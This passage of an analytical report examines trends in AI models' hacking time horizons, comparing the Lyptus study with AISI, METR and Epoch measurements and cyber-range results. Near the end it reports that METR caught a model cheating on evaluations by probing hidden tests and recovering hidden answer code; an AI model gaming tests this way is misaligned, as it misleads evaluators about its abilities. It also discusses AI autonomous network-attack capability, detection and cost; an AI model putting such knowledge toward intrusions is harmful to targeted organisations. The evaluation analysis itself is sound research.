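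Clark's list of 15 models sets an upper limit on how many models each trend is based on. GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were open-weight models behind the leaders, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a smaller model than Opus 4.6. Without those three, the long trend uses at most 12 models and the recent trend at most nine. Of those nine, all but Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were released within about a year of each other.

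With so few data points, one or two horizons can noticeably change the doubling time. The table shows how it would change if some of the measured horizons were wrong by a factor of two. The calculations assume that these sets of 12 and nine models are the right ones, and they date each model by its month of release.

| Horizon changed | Trend | Doubling time if the horizon is doubled | Doubling time if it is halved |
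|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9.8 months | 10.5 months | 9.2 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.7 months | 6.6 months | 5.0 months |
| Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o | 5.7 months | 7.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.7 months | 4.9 months | 6.9 months |

The long trend is more robust than it looks because it covers seven years. The recent trend covers less than two years and depends more on the two models from 2024 than on the two from 2026.

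Researchers can estimate this kind of uncertainty by resampling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits straight lines to METR's horizons from 2019 and from 2023. It then draws a new set of models at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refits the line, repeating this 10,000 times. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles shows how much the trend depends on which models were included. The paper notes that this range leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. To include it, researchers have to resample the tasks too, as AISI does when it calculates error bars for each model's horizon.

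Resampling would not work well on the recent Lyptus trend. If the trend rests on nine models, about one resample in ten would contain neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4o, and the slope would then depend entirely on models released within a year of each other. A simpler check is to leave out one model at a time. AISI did this with its own doubling-time estimate of 4.7 months, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it dropped. The same check on the Lyptus data would take a few minutes.

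### The long trend by hand

The time horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6, a 384-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but GPT-2 has two plausible release dates. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version then, and released the full model that November.

| GPT-2 release date | Months to Opus 4.6 | Months per doubling |
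|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 84 | 9.8 |
| November 2019 | 75 | 8.7 |

With the February date, the hand calculation gives the study's 9.8 months. This supports the size of the figure but does not confirm the regression, because the hand calculation draws a line through only two models, GPT-2 and Opus 4.6. The regression uses least squares to fit a line to all the models. That line need not pass through either of those two, and it passes below Opus 4.6.

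The regression is also less sensitive to GPT-2's date than the hand calculation is. If the models lay close to the fitted line, changing the date by nine months would change the regression's doubling time by only about half a month, because the other models also determine the line's slope. The same change alters the hand-calculated doubling time by more than a month.

If the researchers used the February date, the match implies that the data curve upward, as they would if progress had sped up. A line with a doubling time of 9.8 months would then rise as much between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 as the horizons did, so both models would lie the same distance above it. In a least-squares fit, the distances above and below the line cancel out, so the models in between would lie below it on average. With the November date, GPT-2 could lie on the line or below it, and this argument fails.

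### Has progress sped up since 2024?

Comparing the long trend's doubling time of 9.8 months with the recent 5.7 understates any acceleration, because the long trend includes the recent models. It is fairer to compare growth before and after 2024. Extending the 5.7-month trend back from Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 12 minutes in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Growth from GPT-2's 30 seconds to 12 minutes is 4.6 doublings. That took 52 or 61 months, depending on the date used for GPT-2, so the horizon would have doubled every 11 to 13 months. If these rough figures are right, growth has become about twice as fast.

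The early rate is based on only three models, none of them from 2021 or 2023. GPT-4, released in 2023, is missing. Growth could have sped up at any point between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, or gradually over the whole period, and three early models are too few to tell which.

The study starts its recent trend in 2024, but starting it in January 2023 would select exactly the same models, because the study has none from 2023. The researchers also had a precedent for choosing 2024, since Kwa and colleagues had already written that growth on software tasks "may have accelerated since 2024". Still, if researchers try several dates and report the one with the sharpest bend, chance alone will often produce an apparent acceleration. Starting the trend in 2025 would remove Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o and leave about a year of data.

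The strength of the evidence that the two rates differ depends on how closely the models follow the fitted lines. If the 12 models in the long trend and the nine in the recent one typically lay within a factor of 1.4 of their lines, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 8.8 to 11.1 months for the long trend and 4.5 to 7.9 for the recent one, which is fairly good evidence of acceleration. If the models typically lay a factor of two from the lines, the intervals would be 8.0 to 12.8 months and 3.7 to 12.8, and the data would be quite compatible with a single steady rate.

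A more direct test fits one line with a bend in it to all the models:

log₂ H = a + s × t + k × max(0, t − t₀)

The slope is s before the date t₀ and s + k afterwards. If k is clearly above zero, growth sped up. This model avoids comparing two lines that share most of their data. Repeating the fit with different values of t₀ would show how much the answer depends on the date.

**From text completion to agents.** Unlike GPT-2 and GPT-3, recent models can use tools, and learning to do so may have produced a one-time jump in the horizon. If the jump came before 2024, it steepened the long trend but not the recent one, so the acceleration looks smaller than it was. If terminal commands are unusually easy for models, the oldest models' horizons are too long, which flattens the long trend and makes the acceleration look larger. It is hard to know which effect is stronger.

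A one-time jump within the recent period would be a bigger problem for the 5.7-month figure. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o came out before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AISI dates the arrival of reasoning models to late 2024, and the later models in the Lyptus study are all reasoning models. If this change doubled the horizon once and growth was otherwise steady, the steady doubling time would be about 7.7 months, by the calculation in the table. But AISI's own trend begins with reasoning models and is even steeper, which is evidence against explaining the whole acceleration this way.

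The two newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, lie above the long line, which adds little because recent models should lie above it if growth sped up. They also lie above the recent line, which weakly suggests that growth has sped up further. This evidence is weak because two models would both lie above the line about a quarter of the time if models fell above or below it at random. The two results are also not fully independent, since both models attempted the same tasks, and overestimated human times for the longest tasks would have raised both horizons.

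A fairer test would fit the trend to models released before 2026 and compare its predictions for these two with their actual results. *The Customer Is the Builder* does the same kind of check on METR's data.

Successive doublings of human time may also represent different gains in ability, as Nguyen and Fithian found for software. They suggest plotting a model's estimated ability, or its chance of success on tasks of a fixed length, against its release date. If such plots for hacking also bent around 2024, the bend would be much harder to dismiss as a quirk of measuring ability in minutes. The published 5.7 months is a reasonable estimate of the recent doubling time. Growth has probably been faster since 2024 than before, but how much faster is much less certain.

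### What each rate would mean if it continued

Starting from 3.2 hours and growing at a steady rate, the horizon after m months would be

H = 3.2 × 2^(m/d)

where d is the doubling time. After ten months that gives 10.8 hours on the recent trend and 6.5 hours on the long one. The same formula gives the time needed to reach longer horizons, here the working day, week, month and year that *The Customer Is the Builder* uses for software.

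| Time horizon | Months from 3.2 hours, doubling every 5.7 months | Months from 3.2 hours, doubling every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 8 | 13 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 21 | 36 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 33 | 56 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 53 | 91 |

These calculations show how quickly a modest difference in the doubling time adds up, but they are not forecasts. The two trends differ by about five months for a time horizon of a working day and by more than three years for a working year. AISI similarly calls its own curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

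The starting point is also slightly high, because Opus 4.6 lies above the recent trend line. If the line was at 2.3 hours in February 2026, for example, starting from it would make every date on the faster trend nearly three months later.

Nobody has measured the tasks at longer horizons. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect new, longer tasks to keep the nearly linear relationship between human time and difficulty that METR's existing long tasks show. A 2,000-hour hacking task might be far harder for a model than the curve would predict, or not much harder than a 200-hour one. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR in excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from its fit, but it extends the fitted line well past that point.

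Doubling the horizon also raises the chance of completing any one task only modestly. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, raising the horizon from 3.2 to 6.4 hours increases the chance of completing a 6.4-hour task from 35% to 50%.

### How far behind open-weight models are

To express an open-weight model's position as a lag, researchers ask how long ago the best closed models had the same ability. One method uses the trend line:

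lag = d × log₂(H_line / H_open)

H_line is the frontier trend's time horizon when the open-weight model came out, and H_open is that model's horizon. On the recent trend, GLM-5's lag of 5.7 months is one doubling, so its horizon was about half the frontier's, or roughly 1.6 hours. If the doubling time were 9.8 months, the same lag would put GLM-5 at about two-thirds of the frontier, so the gap in hours for a given lag depends on the doubling time.

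Another method is to find a closed model with similar results and subtract the release dates. Clark and The Decoder do not report which method the Lyptus team used. The trend line or something like it seems more likely, because GLM-5 came out in February 2026 and the study included no closed model from around August 2025 to compare it with.

The Decoder reports the result as a lag for open-source models in general, but the passage Clark quotes from the study gives it only for GLM-5. One model is weak evidence for a general lag. If GLM-5's true horizon were 1.5 times longer than measured, the lag would be 2.4 months, and if it were 1.5 times shorter, the lag would be 9.0 months. The lag also depends on when it is measured, since it is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows as closed models improve, until someone releases a better open-weight one.

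Results also vary a good deal between models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports a UK–US test in July 2026 in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The American models are unnamed and the scores are percentages, so the gap can't be converted into months. But someone who tested only Kimi K3 would have a very different impression of open-weight models from someone who tested GLM-5.

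A broader estimate came the same month in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched two newer models with closed models of similar ability, using two kinds of test:

| Open-weight model | 70 separate hacking tasks | Simulated attack on a corporate network |
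|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

On the separate tasks, each model had five attempts with 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, and the pairings stayed the same when AISI used 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. The 32-step network attack, a cyber range called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

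The headline lag of four to seven months is for the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than a closed model that was seven months older and already behind the frontier when it came out, so its lag on that test was longer than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few test networks, and when a model stalls, it is unclear whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also did little to tune its setup for the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

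Lyptus's 5.7-month lag falls within AISI's range, which makes it more believable as typical for a leading open-weight model at release. On the recent Lyptus trend, a model four to seven months behind the frontier has a time horizon about 60% to 40% as long as the frontier's.

Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out differences in price. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same money would therefore buy about 70 times as many tokens with DeepSeek's model as with Opus 4.5. The extra tokens would not necessarily get it past the steps where it stalls, but on tasks where more attempts help, the practical gap could be smaller than the lag suggests.

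AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the gap had "broadly held". On three new ranges with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, released the model in October but did not publish its weights until November. The lag was therefore about four months to the model's release and five to the publication of its weights, when anyone could download the model and run it privately.

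## Other measurements and the models that came later

### A second measurement of hacking

In May 2026, AISI published the closest thing to a repeat of the Lyptus study. It also measures models by how long tasks take human experts, but it uses different tasks and experts and a stricter threshold.

The tasks are private, so developers are much less likely to have trained on them than on the public benchmarks that Lyptus used. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have completed them. Each model gets a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. The main result is the 80% horizon.

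In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the best models since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

AISI's estimate had just dropped by more than three months in one winter, so it can move more than is suggested by the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI got by leaving out one model at a time. New models presumably account for much of the drop. AISI doesn't give the period behind the eight-month figure, so an earlier starting date for that figure could also explain some of it.

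### Software horizons

Kwa and colleagues originally found a doubling time of about seven months for software. METR revised its measurements in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the choice of tasks. The enlarged set of 228 tasks includes 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had human timings for only five of those 31.

METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and many changed considerably. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

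METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a small part to switching from its own test software to AISI's Inspect. On the old tasks, switching software alone changed GPT-4o's result from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164, though some of that difference is also due to chance.

So a partly new set of tasks changed the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by about a fifth. A change of that size would turn the Lyptus study's 5.7 months into 4.5 or 7.2 months.

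Errors in the human times seem to matter less. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the small number of attempts, the people who gave up, and the tasks with only an estimated time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

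This result is expected if most timing errors affect short and long tasks alike. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The long tasks would then look too short, and true progress would be faster than METR estimated. The result also applies less well to hacking, because METR measured most of its human times, while most of the long ones in the Lyptus study are probably estimates.

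### Which differences are real

The table gives the main estimates. Figures that the sources report in days appear here in months.

| Source | Domain | Threshold | Token cap | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | 2 million | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | 2 million | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | – | – | 8 months |
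| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 2.5 million | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 50% | – | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | – | Since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | – | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | – | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| *The Customer Is the Builder*, from METR's data | Software | 50% | – | Since 2023 | 4.2 months |
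| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 80% | – | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

A dash means the source gives no single figure. METR's runs also have a token limit, but METR checks afterwards whether each model had enough tokens.

Much of the spread comes from the starting date. METR's January figures range from 6.4 to 2.9 months, depending on how far back the trend goes. People often quote a figure without saying which period it covers. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months. That is roughly the rate since 2023, while the 2025 paper gave seven months.

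The doubling times of 5.7 months in the Lyptus study and 4.7 months in AISI's are close enough that they could be consistent. The token caps are nearly equal, the 50% and 80% horizons usually double at about the same rate, and a different choice of tasks could produce a gap of this size. Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the gap because it would make the Lyptus trend steeper than AISI's, but the Lyptus trend is less steep.

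Estimates of how progress in hacking compares with progress in software are harder to reconcile. Since 2024, the software horizon has doubled every 2.9 months and the Lyptus hacking horizon every 5.7, about half as fast. But AISI's doubling times for the period since late 2024 are nearly the same, at 4.7 months for hacking and 4.2 for software.

METR's and AISI's growth rates for software differ partly because software horizons grew very quickly during 2024. AISI starts its trend with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, while METR's figure since 2024 also includes the models just before it. The arrival of reasoning models therefore raises METR's growth rate but not AISI's.

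The rest may come from distortions at both ends of the Lyptus trend. GPT-4o had a software horizon of about five minutes on METR's revised tasks, while the recent Lyptus trend line for hacking was probably at 10 to 15 minutes when that model came out. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours for software and 3.2 hours for hacking. Hacking horizons would have gone from two or three times as long as software horizons to about a quarter as long.

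Hacking may really have fallen behind. But easy terminal commands may have lengthened the 2024 hacking horizons, and the two-million-token cap probably shortened the 2026 ones. Either effect would make 5.7 months an overestimate of the doubling time.

The 3.2-hour and 12-hour horizons do not necessarily conflict. METR has found that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

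### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reach the ceiling

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better in AISI's tests than either of its trends predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

Six tasks are very few to judge a horizon by. If a model's true success rate on tasks of this length were 80%, and it either always or never solved a given task, it would still complete all six about 26% of the time. With a true rate of 61%, it would do so about 5% of the time. A perfect score on six tasks is therefore compatible with an 80% horizon of around ten hours or of several weeks.

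AISI calculates its error bars by resampling its own tasks and runs 1,000 times. Because Mythos Preview never failed a long task, none of those samples can contain such a failure. The upper end of the range therefore depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. AISI concluded it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Both models did less well on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, even though these runs allowed up to 50 million tokens. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4%. The Mythos Preview result comes from an earlier version of the model, and the expert tasks may not be the ones in the horizon study. Still, some of AISI's longest tasks seem to be laborious for a person but not especially difficult for a model.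 Measuring later models will require tasks that are both long and hard for models.

METR reached the limit of its software tasks at about the same time. Adding long tasks had at first made its estimates more precise, lowering the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the new model had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, so the added precision was already gone. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the expanded set was nearly saturated.

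The human completion times for the longest tasks add modestly to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task would lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by 10% to 15%.

In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest software horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would exceed roughly 15 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) already considered this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally, but even the low end of its interval was about as long as the best estimate for Opus 4.5.

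On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a horizon estimate. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the strongest models, because each measurement takes at least a week or two and METR skips some releases.

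Including Mythos Preview shortens AISI's estimate of the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The evidence is too weak to conclude that the model was a leap in hacking but an ordinary step in software, because the software tasks stop giving reliable results at 16 hours and would make even a very large leap look modest. The version METR tested was also an early one, and later versions were better at hacking.

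### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In its June 2026 review of the evidence on the Mythos models, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index, which puts models on a single scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch's general index can use many benchmarks but has no natural unit, and the same is true of the hacking index. It doesn't include how long tasks take humans, so it gives no time horizon or doubling time. Epoch can still fit a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and estimate when that line would have reached a given model's score.

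By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. On the recent Lyptus trend, a seven-month lead would make Mythos Preview's horizon 2.3 times as long as predicted, with an interval of 1.4 to 4.9 times. This conversion is rough because the two trends come from different data.

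The review also explains why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used a version of Mythos Preview from before its April release, and that version was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks such as Cybench, on which neither model had much room to improve.

Epoch AI's index reuses the Lyptus study's results only for InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash, which are so easy that they can't distinguish the strongest models from one another. The index also includes CVE-Bench, CyberGym, Cybench and the hardest part of NYU CTF Bench, with scores from other sources. Its estimate for Mythos Preview is therefore largely independent of the Lyptus team's work, even though the two projects share many tasks.

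Most of the jump came from newer or harder tests:

- **ExploitBench** has 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model scores higher the closer its exploit comes to full control.
- **ExploitGym** has 898 vulnerabilities, some of which nobody may be able to exploit in the required way. Its creators put the share that is possible at 60% to 70%, so Epoch counted 65% as a perfect score.
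- **SCONE-Bench** has 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited all of them, according to Anthropic, which also created the benchmark.
- **AISI's cyber ranges** simulate attacks on whole networks.

Nearly all of the index measures how well models exploit flaws. The best models had saturated every public benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at what happened when companies used Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

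These figures could reflect a better model or more spending on the search. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE found that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented as examples. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

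The companies' own reports give mixed evidence. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but the model found no new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks wrote that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Neither report compares Mythos Preview with an older model on the same code and budget, which would settle the question.

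The best counterexample is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI reasonably takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities, but curl is not well suited to comparing models. If people and older tools had already removed nearly all of its serious flaws, even a much better model would have found few. A fairer test would give old and new models equal budgets and run them on less thoroughly checked code.

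Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main practical improvement in finding flaws is probably in sorting and checking them. It raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and rates the severity of flaws more accurately, partly because it can often confirm a flaw by writing a working exploit. For a company with thousands of AI-generated reports to read, this could matter more than finding more flaws.

The same gap limits what one can conclude from the 5.7-month doubling time. Every task in the Lyptus study, whether a puzzle or based on a real vulnerability, contains a known weakness, so the study doesn't measure how quickly models are improving at finding unknown flaws in software that may have none.

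### Measuring the models of late 2026

METR's next difficulty was cheating. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same simple scaffold (METR, 2026). In one case, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it recovered hidden source code containing the expected answer.

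The horizon then depended heavily on how METR detected and handled such runs. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly, and counting it as a success rewards the cheating. Leaving such runs out may remove some of the few long tasks the estimate depends on.

In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The summary gives no new doubling time.

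The models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the results useful. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

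Hacking lies between the two kinds of work. A program can check at once whether an exploit works, so writing exploits suits the training methods that have driven progress in coding and mathematics. Other parts of an attack are harder to score, such as choosing a target or deciding whether a step is worth the risk of detection. The hacking horizons almost entirely measure the part that a program can check.

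For models released after the spring of 2026, the available hacking results mostly rank models or give percentages. Epoch AI considered Claude Mythos 5, released in June, modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores are low enough that the benchmark can still measure improvement in later models, but they can't extend the Lyptus trend unless someone works out how long the same attacks take a person.

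In May, AISI was developing new cyber ranges with active defences, and its December comparison of models used better-defended ranges. A lower token cap would make the old tasks difficult again, but the results would increasingly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens rather than what it can do.

If the recent Lyptus trend has continued, the best models of December 2026 have a hacking horizon of about 11 hours with a budget of two million tokens. That is probably longer than nearly all of the study's tasks, so testing the new models on those tasks could show that the horizon is still growing, but not whether it is still doubling every 5.7 months.

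## What the trend says about real attacks

The tasks behind the 3.2-hour horizon each cover only part of an attack. The task designers chose a weak system, gave the model access to it and wrote a program to score the result. A real attacker starts with only a motive and a target organisation, and has to find a weak system and judge whether the attack worked.

The attacker must first find a way in. A company may have thousands of computers, perhaps none with a weakness the attacker can use. Once inside, the attacker has to stay unnoticed. A model working on a practice puzzle can try a thousand wrong inputs and use up only tokens, but on a monitored network any of them could alert the security team. The steps also depend on one another, since a password from one machine may only become useful hours later on another. Finally, the attacker gets no confirmation of success. A spy who has copied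 ten thousand documents may not know whether they include the important ones.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says AISI moved away from adapted public CTFs for similar reasons. These CTFs lack realism and complexity, and they represent defensive monitoring poorly.

The Lyptus team claims a growth rate for tasks of this kind, but Clark and The Decoder report no claim from the team about how often a model would get through a defended network. Before the study, Peters wrote that horizon plots were meant for "legibility", not "definitive risk verdicts". A policymaker can understand what it means to complete a six-minute task half the time, and can then ask what it would take to reach hour-long or day-long intrusions. Peters expected the plots to inform that discussion. The study's comparison with half a working day of professional work is easier to misread, because a professional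 spends part of the day deciding where to look.

The cost of linking many steps depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose each of n steps succeeds with probability q and goes unnoticed with probability u, and either kind of failure ends the attack. The chance of completing them all is

P = (q × u)^n

If an attack takes 32 steps and the model has a 99% chance of succeeding at each one, the whole attack has a 72% chance of success when nobody is watching. If each step also has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, that falls to 14%. The model can also retry a failed step until it works if the network is unwatched, but monitoring makes every retry another chance of detection.

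### The first two cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges test this linking directly. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted two ranges: The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

With a budget of ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps. Raising the budget from ten million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator.

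Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, so the tenfold increase added about six steps. If each further tenfold increase added the same number, the other 16 steps would take nearly 40 billion tokens. If AISI's later estimate of $85 per 100 million tokens applied, one run would cost a little over $30,000, which a government could easily afford.

But this assumes that the later steps are no harder than the earlier ones, when the later ones take people much longer. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps. A human expert would need about six hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole attack, so the first 22 steps average about 16 minutes each and the last ten about 48. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack from 14 hours to 20. That increase is about half a doubling, or three months of progress on the recent Lyptus trend.

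On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. Newer models soon completed both ranges:

| Model and report | The Last Ones, completed runs | Cooling Tower, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

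The first GPT-5.5 result comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the others from AISI. Ten runs are too few to rank these models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. The early failure on Cooling Tower is also weak evidence about models' ability to attack industrial equipment, because AISI found that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range.

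In October, the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They went from a compromise at the outer edge of the system to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

AISI did not calculate time horizons from its ranges because it had only two, but one of them, The Last Ones, allows a rough check on the Lyptus figures. Suppose that a large token budget had lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon to 10.5 hours, as it did for GPT-5.3 Codex. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, the model would complete a 20-hour task 36% of the time, but it did not complete the range in any of its ten runs. The chance of that would be about 1% if the runs were independent. They were not independent, because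 a single step that the model could not do would have stopped all ten, so the result is only weak evidence that a linked attack is harder for models than a single task of the same length.

Both ranges were also easier to attack than a real company's network. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access.

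### A range without a planted route

AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

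The models started from a machine with network access but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research department's systems and gave them no other guidance. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
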